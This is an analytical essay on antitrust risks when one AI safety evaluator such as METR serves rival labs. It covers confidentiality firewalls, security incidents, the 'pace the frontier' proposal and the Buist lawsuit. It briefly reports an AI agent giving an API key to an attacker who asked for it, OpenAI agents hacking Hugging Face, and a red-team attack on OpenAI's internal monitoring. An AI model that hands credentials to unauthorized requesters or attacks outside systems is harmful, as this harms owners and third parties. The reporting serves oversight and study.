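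A company could also withdraw without any public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. This makes the report a weaker check on the industry, because METR would not have told readers if a fifth company had started and then withdrawn. It is more reassuring from an antitrust point of view, because each lab could withdraw for any reason and lose nothing by having started. The toy makers, by contrast, had wanted to know before committing themselves that their competitors would join.

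The timing probably also helped. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. A rival that hears about a periodic review of a whole company learns much less about launch dates than one that hears about a test of a single new model. METR chose regular intervals because it thought tying assessments to public releases was a poor way to catch dangers from models that companies were already using internally.

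### Why METR avoided comparisons

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the report. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details are missing without a note to readers. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

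METR's motive was diplomatic, but an antitrust lawyer might also have advised against comparing the labs' models. A ranking of unreleased models would have shown each lab how far ahead or behind it was, which could have affected how soon it released its next model. But customers might have used a public ranking to choose a safer company, and the lowest-ranked company would have had a strong reason to improve.

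Labs can still learn about each other from a report without rankings. METR wrote that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. This matters for safety because people can read written reasoning and look for signs of trouble. But Google, for example, also learned that as of March, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not built their best models around a design that could do this, which would be useful to know if Google was considering such a design itself.

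Hiding the companies' names offers limited protection when there are only four. The table shows what lab A can work out if a report gives the number of labs that use a training method without naming them.

| Labs using the method | If lab A uses it | If lab A does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | No rival uses it |
| One | No rival uses it | One of its three rivals uses it |
| Two | One of its three rivals uses it | Two of its three rivals use it |
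| Three | Two of its three rivals use it | All three rivals use it |
| All four | All three rivals use it | Impossible |

In four of the eight possible cases, lab A learns exactly what every rival does. In the others, one piece of outside news could be enough for lab A to work it out. If lab A knows that one of its three rivals uses the method, and B and C have both said publicly that they don't, then D must be the one that does.

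METR's statement about written reasoning covers all four companies, so readers don't have to guess which ones it describes. It is still fairly easy to defend, because anyone could read it, it described no company's architecture in detail, and it gave the public a reason to think that monitoring these models' reasoning was likely to work.

### Vetoes in METR's other work

METR had less editorial freedom when it worked for one company at a time. On 6 March, while the four-company assessment was still under way, Anthropic gave a small METR team confidential evidence about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the team discussed the evidence with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from the review or veto it entirely.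 It did neither, even though METR called the evidence inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion, which METR thought was right for other reasons. METR said it hoped to limit companies to redactions in future.

An evaluation for OpenAI, published in June, came with similar conditions. METR (2026) disclosed in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post because METR had received sensitive information.

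These rights protect a lab against what METR publishes, but they do little to stop a METR employee from privately telling a competitor what they know. To prevent that, the lab depends on its nondisclosure agreement and METR's internal rules.

METR also reused confidential evidence across projects. Its Anthropic review drew on material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI updated answers it had first given for the *Frontier Risk Report*. In both cases, METR used the information only in its work on the company that had supplied it, and reusing it saved time. But confidential information can then remain in use at METR long after the original project ends, and the longer it does, the more people are likely to learn it.

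### Two security incidents

*Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from the spring. METR found no evidence that attackers had obtained sensitive information in either.

In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had relied largely on AI to write the app, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key that METR used to run public models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which a developer had given METR for free. METR therefore did not directly lose that sum, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* pointed out.

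METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use enormous amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. It also had no bill to alert it and could not set a spending limit on the key.

The researcher had no access to unreleased models or company secrets, so there were none on the server to steal. This is good evidence that limiting access works, but METR was also lucky, because someone with more valuable credentials could have made the same mistake. METR later clarified and expanded its rules on putting its data or credentials on outside machines.

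In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's public websites for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public site. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but someone had included some data from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

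The hackers had tried that part of the site in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had found the flaw. METR had taken the site down after the tip, then put it back up a few days later without noticing the flaw. The table lists what the two incidents exposed, using METR's categories.

| Category | Examples | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts on METR's website | Already public | Already public |
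| Generic access | Unpublished results on public models, and keys to those models | Attacker stole one key | Unpublished results open to anyone who found the flaw |
| Sensitive access | Outputs of private models, hidden reasoning, and keys to either | No sign of exposure | Some outputs open in the same way, with no sign that attackers read them |
| Highly sensitive | Architectures, training methods, release dates and internal incidents | No sign of exposure | No sign of exposure |

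The facts that would help a rival most are in the bottom row, so the May incident was far from the worst outcome. But it exposed a weakness in the firewall. Once private data was in a database for public models, the protections for private data no longer applied to it. The same error inside METR could show one lab's results to a researcher working with another lab, and no outside security researcher would report it.

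METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public websites onto a separate system, so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data. Calif, its outside security consultant, carried out more test attacks. METR showed the update to several of the AI companies before publishing it and changed some of the wording after they commented.

Outside security auditors had earlier certified METR under SOC 2, a common standard for protecting data. The certificate was Type I, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date. A Type II audit, which checks whether the controls worked over a period of months, would have been a better test of whether staff were following the rules.

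### What other evaluators publish

Apollo Research, which has also tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, describes its rules in less detail. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical. Every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to justify it. This is a sensible default because anything a researcher forgets to classify will be too secret rather than too open.

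Apollo's norms contain no rule about keeping one lab's information from people who work with another. Apollo may have an unpublished rule, since it invites partners worried about their intellectual property to ask for details of its security.

Apollo Research generally asks labs to pay the market rate, but it refuses payment that depends on the result and does not accept grants or investments from companies it evaluates. METR takes no payment from AI companies and turns down donations from people who work at frontier labs. Both policies are meant to keep the evaluator honest about the lab it is testing, which is a separate problem from keeping that lab's information confidential.

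Apollo removes employees from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated. An employee with shares in OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models, because she might go easy on them. But the rule as published would let her test Anthropic's models, where she would learn a competitor's secrets while owning part of OpenAI. An evaluator worried about leaks would be at least as concerned about the second case.

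SecureBio, the biology nonprofit, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It applies the same published principles to every model it assesses, and says their purpose is transparency and integrity. The principles expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. With a shared standard, evaluators could eventually avoid writing their own rules for keeping clients' information apart, and labs and the public would be able to see when an evaluator fell short.

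### Secrecy, security or antitrust

METR says in its policy that the confidentiality measures are mainly meant to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems, and also to limit the damage a disloyal employee could do. The August update is about outside attackers. METR does not mention antitrust law in either document, nor does Apollo in its norms.

This is understandable, since the labs are METR's partners and ask it for discretion. Many of the same measures also reduce the antitrust risk. A researcher who has never seen one lab's results can't pass them to another, by accident or as a favour. The rule on commenting about labs is especially useful because it covers vague remarks that reveal something about several companies at once.

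Rules written with antitrust in mind would probably pay more attention to who talks to the labs. Agri Stats's settlement requires it to keep the most sensitive sales data away from the account managers who advise meat processors. METR does something closer to the opposite, because the researchers who have studied a model most closely are often the best people to discuss it with its developer. METR's public policy doesn't stop those researchers from moving on to a competitor's model next.

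They would also cover disclosures that a lab wants. The FTC barred Toys "R" Us from passing one supplier's plans to another, and the toy makers had been eager to hear those plans. Suppose lab A asks METR to tell lab B that lab A will hold back its next model until September. METR puts release dates in its most sensitive category, so an employee would normally refuse to discuss one. But the secret belongs to lab A, so a policy against leaks gives the employee no clear reason to refuse the request.

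## Evaluators inside the labs and the slowdown lawsuit, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged AI companies to coordinate and improve their models more slowly. He also asked every frontier lab to host embedded evaluators, who would check that it kept its commitments. METR had spent the spring working out what four companies' AI agents might do. Under Amodei's plan, an evaluator like METR would also help rivals trust each other's promises. On 18 September, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued.

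### Amodei's plan and the waiver

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a post critical of the plan, includes the essay's passage on evaluators. Under the plan, each company would give a team such as METR's ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify the company's safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and said Anthropic would take it regardless of what the other companies did.

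A lab has little reason to rely on a competitor's promise to slow down if it can't check that the promise is being kept. Suppose lab A is willing to spend three extra months testing its next model if lab B does the same. Lab A can't see lab B's training runs, and if lab B carries on, lab A will have lost customers for nothing. An evaluator inside lab B could see whether it had stopped. The toy makers had the same worry about each other's sales to the warehouse clubs, and Goddu's inspections eased it.

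Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government, and the Sherman Act does not apply to federal agencies. METR is a private nonprofit, so it would not have that protection if a court decided it was helping rivals police an unlawful agreement.

Amodei knew that coordination would raise antitrust problems. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the talks or "at least" enabled them. The government wouldn't need to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

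It is unclear who could issue such a waiver. The Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but customers and states can still sue. Congress could pass an exemption, or the labs could use the Defense Production Act's procedure for voluntary agreements. Amodei wanted a slowdown as well as talks, and a waiver for the talks might not cover a resulting agreement to slow down.

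### The rivals reply

Three rivals responded publicly the same day. The table gives their statements as they appear in the subscribers' complaint, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

| Who replied | What he said | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | The first step of Amodei's plan |
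| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay was the right path forward, and fitted with an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier | Nothing specific |

On 14 September, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements, but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

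An exemption looked unlikely in any case. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Fortune reported that he had called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

### Buist v. Anthropic

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* on 18 September in the federal trial court for Northern California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for one of these services. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, but no evaluator.

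The plaintiffs' only claim is that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They allege a direct horizontal agreement, so they don't have to prove that anyone in the middle connected the companies. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for safety rules, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could escape human control if profit-making companies decide safety questions through private agreements, so he shares at least some of Amodei's fears.

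The plaintiffs say that the companies sell access to their best models and to steady improvements, so a subscriber who pays the same price for slower improvement gets less for her money. They call this a quality-adjusted overcharge, and they do not claim that subscription prices rose. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and an agreement delays a model by two months. If that model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to her, she has lost $10 and could claim triple that amount, or $30. If 10 million subscribers were in the same position, the companies would owe $300 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of them.

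Proving such a loss would be hard, because an expert would have to estimate how good a model would have been on a date when it didn't exist. The companies also had their own reasons to slow down. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. The plaintiffs would have to separate any delay caused by the agreement from the delay each company would have chosen alone.

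As of 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

### A conspiracy in public

Most plaintiffs in Section 1 cases can show that competitors behaved alike but have trouble showing that they communicated. The *Buist* plaintiffs can cite public communication but have trouble showing similar behavior, because they sued when the companies had had less than a week to act on any agreement. Their complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and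 confirmed in public". The plaintiffs concede that products on sale had not yet changed, but allege that the companies' incentives to invest and release had changed.

An agreement can violate Section 1 before it has any effect, but a private plaintiff must also show an injury to win damages, or a threatened injury to win an injunction. An injunction therefore looks easier to win than damages, at least until the plaintiff can show that some models are late.

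The evidence of an agreement is stronger against OpenAI than against SpaceXAI. Musk said that Amodei was right, which does not commit SpaceXAI to anything, and the complaint does not place SpaceXAI in the alleged talks among the other three companies. Altman, however, promised to do something. The case against OpenAI depends largely on whether he promised to hold back a model or just to let evaluators in, because only holding back a model restricts what a lab sells.

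The private talks may matter more than the essay. The plaintiffs allege that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July saying that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since then. If a company says that competition prevents it from slowing down alone, and then slows down with its rivals, a plaintiff can use that statement as a plus factor. The publishers' wish for "a common strategy" against Amazon hurt Apple for the same reason. But a working group on safety could discuss many lawful subjects, such as how to stop models from escaping, and nobody outside this one knows what its members discussed.

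The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. This is probably the weakest part of the complaint. Careful companies ask about antitrust law before many lawful projects. Altman said he would start "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, which sounds more like demonstrating that models are safe than delaying them.

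The Federal Trade Commission could act even if no rival had accepted Amodei's proposal, because its own statute does not require an agreement. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to explain how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. Amodei has a much better explanation for publishing his essay, because it was also addressed to the public and the government.

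### Does safety excuse a slowdown?

The complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and it may not need to. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The labs could argue that making their products safer made them better. They would find it harder to argue that the race between them was itself the danger, which is close to what Amodei wrote.

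The government has treated an agreement to innovate more slowly as an antitrust problem before. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting anything, so the case is not a precedent. It also differs from the labs' plan, because more competition between the car makers would have given the public cleaner air, while faster competition between AI labs might expose the public to more danger. A judge applying the rule of reason might find that difference important, but under the per se rule the labs could not raise it.

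### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic said that it had begun to give a six-member METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic supplied the team's computers and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. This was an improvement for METR, which had accepted a veto in its spring review and said afterwards that it hoped to limit companies to redactions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

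Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them. Some of the information would help people misuse AI, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses and how it trains its models. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish reasoned conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, which would also give them nearly all the information a competitor would want.

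The company also says that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge gives the labs no antitrust immunity, just as officials' encouragement did not protect the oil companies in 1940. But a court would have little reason to object to the pledge, since a lab that hires an evaluator can still release whatever it likes.

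METR staff have also worked inside OpenAI. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

### The other evaluators

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits that mainly do research. Accenture and Hugging Face have other businesses that might benefit from what they learned inside Anthropic.

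Accenture helps companies and governments to use AI. Suppose a bank asks its Accenture consultants whether to sign a two-year contract with OpenAI, while evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, know that Anthropic will release a much cheaper model in six weeks. If the evaluators tell the consultants, the bank might wait. OpenAI would lose a sale, and might guess why. This would not be a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, because nobody would have carried a message between the labs, but the firewall would still have failed. Accenture therefore needs a wall between its evaluators and its consultants, and another between its clients. Large accounting and law firms have used such internal walls for decades.

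When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It expects them to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk directly to employees. This access is much harder to log than access to a model, because METR's software can record who sent a prompt to "playful-panda", but no software records what employees tell evaluators in conversation.

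### Independent of whom?

Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole easily passes the financial test. Even if Accenture received the entire $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. Faculty is much smaller, and its managers might care far more about keeping the contract.

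METR takes no money from Anthropic, and donors had committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August. But METR can't do this work without the lab's permission, so it still depends on Anthropic operationally.

Gyges argued in a September post that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacked independence and staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Gyges quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally have to step aside from that client's audit.

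The October terms addressed part of this criticism by removing the veto, though Anthropic can presumably still end the arrangement. METR also showed in November that it was willing to contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

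Gyges worried that social ties would make METR too kind to Anthropic. Those ties are at least as troubling for the firewall. If a METR researcher shares a flat with an OpenAI engineer, an auditor's independence rules would keep her away from OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, and she might come home every evening knowing things about Anthropic that her flatmate would want to know. Anthropic's criterion about shares has the same gap as Apollo's rule, since it does not mention shares in rival labs. The shared building also makes METR's warning to staff about poorly soundproofed rooms look sensible.

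Staff moves raise a similar concern. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before she started the team, but that was several years ago, and little of what she knew then would help a competitor today. The risk would be greater with someone who left a lab last month, particularly if their first assignment were to evaluate that lab's closest rival. A waiting period before such assignments would reduce the risk and still let METR hire people who understand how labs work.

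### What METR saw in the autumn

METR's largest piece of embedded work began before Amodei's essay. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team worked inside Anthropic to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

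They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main public evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

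This estimate is slightly awkward for the *Buist* plaintiffs because it implies that Anthropic was speeding up. But nearly all the data came from before the alleged agreement, and the plaintiffs could reply that Anthropic would have gone even faster without it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it. The table pairs some of these items with ways a competitor might use them.

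| What METR could see | How a competitor might use it |
|---|---|
| Measurements from each stage of training | Move its own spending to the stage that seems to be paying off |
| Computing power used in each area | Work out which abilities Anthropic is trying hardest to improve |
| Test scores of internal models | Judge how far ahead or behind its own unreleased models are |
| Forecasts for a future model | Decide whether to release a model now or spend longer on it |

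Most of this belongs to METR's most sensitive category, and the last two items are especially relevant to antitrust because they would help a rival predict Anthropic's next move. During the assessment, METR also published its investigation of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face and finished the exercise on OpenAI's monitoring. METR therefore again held recent secrets from two close competitors at once, and this time one set included forecasts.

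### The redactions as a test of the firewall

Information can leave METR through its publications or through what its people say and do. Anthropic tightly controlled publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, said that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

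Rules that METR had published in October allowed it to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These rules let readers know roughly how much they are missing, whereas METR removed some interesting details from the *Frontier Risk Report* without a note.

Descriptions of redactions can also reveal information. If an evaluator writes that its most informative evidence concerned a new training method, and that the lab has redacted the results, a competitor learns that the method exists and that somebody who saw the results thought they mattered. The competitor may well try something similar. METR acknowledged that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to hide.

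Information could also get out through METR's staff, and outsiders can learn very little about that from the redactions. A researcher who read Anthropic's forecast in September still knew it in November, whatever the published report left out. There is no public sign that anyone at METR passed such information on. One small piece of evidence comes from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who worked on the OpenAI investigation. When she wrote about the Anthropic assessment, she called it the work of "some of my colleagues" and based her view on their report and Anthropic's safety policy. That is consistent with a firewall between the two projects, but she would have had to write the same way if she had seen the secret evidence.

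The redactions are also ambiguous evidence about the labs' relations with each other. They suggest that Anthropic was still competing hard, since members of a cartel would have less reason to hide their methods. But a company that wants the whole industry to slow down also has a reason to withhold methods that would help its rivals.

### What readers lost

METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on questions where experts with all the evidence might disagree. Mowshowitz thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the report, but regretted that they covered the analysis of what might slow AI research down. He supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A committee could read the evidence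 without OpenAI seeing it, if its members kept it confidential.

Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show what an evaluator can add even when it can't publish everything. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic let METR publish this correction, which was embarrassing but of little use to a competitor.

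### Cotra's case for open evidence

Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks people talk too soon about evaluators "verifying" safety, because companies make few safety claims precise enough to verify. In her view, evaluators should investigate the important questions as scientists would, and readers should have to trust only that the evaluators are not lying. METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Its report described the methods in an appendix but did not include the prompts or code.

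One of her reasons bears directly on antitrust. She wants each company to know what the others are doing about safety in enough detail to copy it and test whether it works. But she says it is "very tough socially and legally" to share such details privately with a competitor, and people who have tried have found it very difficult. Researchers at AI companies therefore learn mostly from what rivals publish. Publication also lets outside scientists, who gain less from moving fast than the companies' employees do, join the discussion. It also helps everyone judge the evaluators, because one that is too friendly to a lab can conceal this more easily in a vague verdict than in published data.

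Anthropic's reasons for secrecy and Cotra's reasons for openness conflict only partly, because they mostly concern different information. Cotra mainly wants companies to publish how they control their models, including how they monitor them and train them to behave, while Anthropic mainly wanted to hide how it makes its models more capable. A competitor that copied a better monitoring system would become safer without necessarily becoming faster. The subject of the November assessment caused the trouble, because nobody can fully explain why a company's research is speeding up without describing the research.

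Publication is usually safer under antitrust law as well. Exxon and the other oil companies kept their salary surveys to themselves. When METR publishes a finding, customers, journalists and smaller AI companies get it at the same time as the largest labs. If a METR employee gave the finding to OpenAI privately, it would help only OpenAI, and nobody outside could tell whether OpenAI had changed its plans as a result.

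## How the case law applies to evaluators shared by rival labs

As of early December 2026, no public lawsuit or enforcement action appears to have named an AI evaluator as the hub of a conspiracy. The subscribers in *Buist* sued four labs but no evaluator. A court judging an evaluator would therefore have to reason from cases about films, toys, e-books and meat.

In each of the five situations below, one evaluator has separate contracts with four competing labs and has tested an unreleased model from each.

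| What the evaluator does | Is there a rim? | What would prove one | Likely rule | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests each model separately and publishes the results | No | Evidence that the labs agreed how to respond to the scores | Rule of reason, if a court saw any restraint at all | Probably nobody |
| Gives each lab a private report comparing it with its rivals | Perhaps, if the labs agreed to share information | Consent from several labs, each expecting the same comparison in return | Rule of reason | The labs that consented, and the evaluator |
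| Tells each lab that the others will accept a release threshold if it does | Yes, once they accept | Messages carrying the assurances | Per se, unless a court treats the threshold as a genuine safety standard | Every lab that accepted, and the evaluator |
| Checks a joint slowdown and reports breaches to all the labs | Yes, the labs made it themselves | The labs' agreement and the evaluator's reports | Per se, with the same possible exception | The labs, and the evaluator if it knowingly helped |
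| Employs someone who takes one lab's methods to another | No | Evidence that the first lab wanted the transfer | Trade secret law, not Section 1 | The employee, and perhaps the second lab and the evaluator |

### Separate tests with published results

Labs do not conspire by hiring the same evaluator, just as the Las Vegas hotels did not conspire by licensing the same software. Each lab has a reason to want an outside test whatever its rivals do, since customers ask for evidence of safety and Illinois will soon require audits. Published results might still reduce competition slightly. If lab B's model scores badly, lab A may feel safe spending another month on its own model, but it would be reacting to public information.

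The labs might well bargain over publication. A lab could agree to let the evaluator publish embarrassing results only if the other three labs do the same, and the evaluator could then get all four to consent. That would probably be a rim, meaning an agreement among the labs themselves, because each promise depends on the others. But the agreement would give customers more information without reducing what the labs sell them, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the labs should win.

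A lab that the evaluator had no time to test might have a better complaint. Suppose the big cloud companies agreed with the four labs to host only models this evaluator has passed. A fifth lab that couldn't get a test would be in much the same position as Radiant Burners, whose customers couldn't get gas for its burners. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), an analysis of EU competition law, advises that if an audit gives companies a significant advantage, it should be open to every AI company under objective admission rules.

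### A private comparison with rivals

Lab A plans to release a model in March because it fears that a rival will overtake it. The evaluator then privately tells lab A that the model is 12 points ahead of the next best on software tasks, so the lab waits until May. Customers get the model two months later than planned, although neither the labs nor the evaluator has made any promises.

A court would ask why the evaluator could use the rivals' scores. If each lab had consented in order to get the same comparison, the arrangement would resemble the box makers' phone calls, with the evaluator in the role of Agri Stats. If the evaluator had used the scores without permission, the rivals would not have agreed to share anything. They could sue the evaluator for breach of contract, and might also sue lab A if it knew where the scores came from.

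Under the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court described it in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendant must then identify a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful method would have achieved it. The evaluator could say that comparisons help labs find their weaknesses. But it could have given lab A most of that benefit without revealing its rivals' secrets by comparing lab A's model with models already on sale.

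It also matters what the evaluator compares. If it tells lab A that its monitoring catches 60% of simulated attacks and that the best rival's catches 90%, lab A learns that it needs to improve, but it learns very little about when its rivals will launch. Figures on computing power would be much more sensitive. Hua and Belfield single them out because computing power is a large part of an AI company's costs.

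### A threshold that depends on rivals

The evaluator asks each of the four labs to hold back any model that scores above 40 on its bioweapons test until the lab has added stronger safeguards. Each lab expects the delay to cost it $50 million if its rivals release on time but only $10 million if they wait too, and it values the reduced danger at $20 million. Waiting would therefore leave a lab $30 million worse off if it waited alone, but $10 million better off if the others also waited. All four refuse at first, then accept after the evaluator tells each lab that the other three will accept if it does.

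Goddu told the toy makers the same thing, though the evaluator's motive is better. The labs' good intentions would not weaken the inference of an agreement, because each lab accepted something it would have refused unless its rivals accepted it too. It also would not help the labs much if the evaluator had been bluffing when it told the first lab that the others were ready, because the claim would have become true once they had all accepted in reliance on each other.

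The evaluator could instead publish the threshold, explain it and let each lab decide. If all four labs had opposed it for years and then adopted it within a week, a plaintiff would cite *Interstate Circuit*. A judge in California following the guitar ruling would probably want more evidence, particularly if a lab could show that it found the evaluator's reasons convincing.

The labs would try hard to avoid the per se rule. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that an independent auditor using objective tests might help them, by analogy with industries where competitors must cooperate to have a product at all. The usual example is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams need shared rules to play each other. The analogy is weak because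 labs routinely release models without any agreement among themselves, and the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

Felstead also suggests that the auditor could be treated as a standard-setting body, which seems more promising. Federal law requires courts to judge such a body's standards development under the rule of reason, but only if its procedures are open and balanced. The companies that take part do not get this protection. An evaluator that privately passed assurances between four labs would be very unlikely to qualify.

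### Checking a joint slowdown

If the labs have already agreed to slow down, the rim already exists, and a court would ask whether the evaluator joined it. AC-Treuhand's fines suggest that the evaluator could be liable in Europe. A plaintiff in the United States would have to show that the evaluator knew about the common plan and committed itself to helping. A contract to inspect each lab's training runs and tell the others about any breach would probably be enough to show both.

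In 2023, the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed several versions of a coordinated pause. In one, each lab signs a contract only with a "mutual auditor" and promises to pause certain work if its own model or another lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If lab B's model fails, the auditor tells labs A, C and D, and they stop similar work even though their own models passed.

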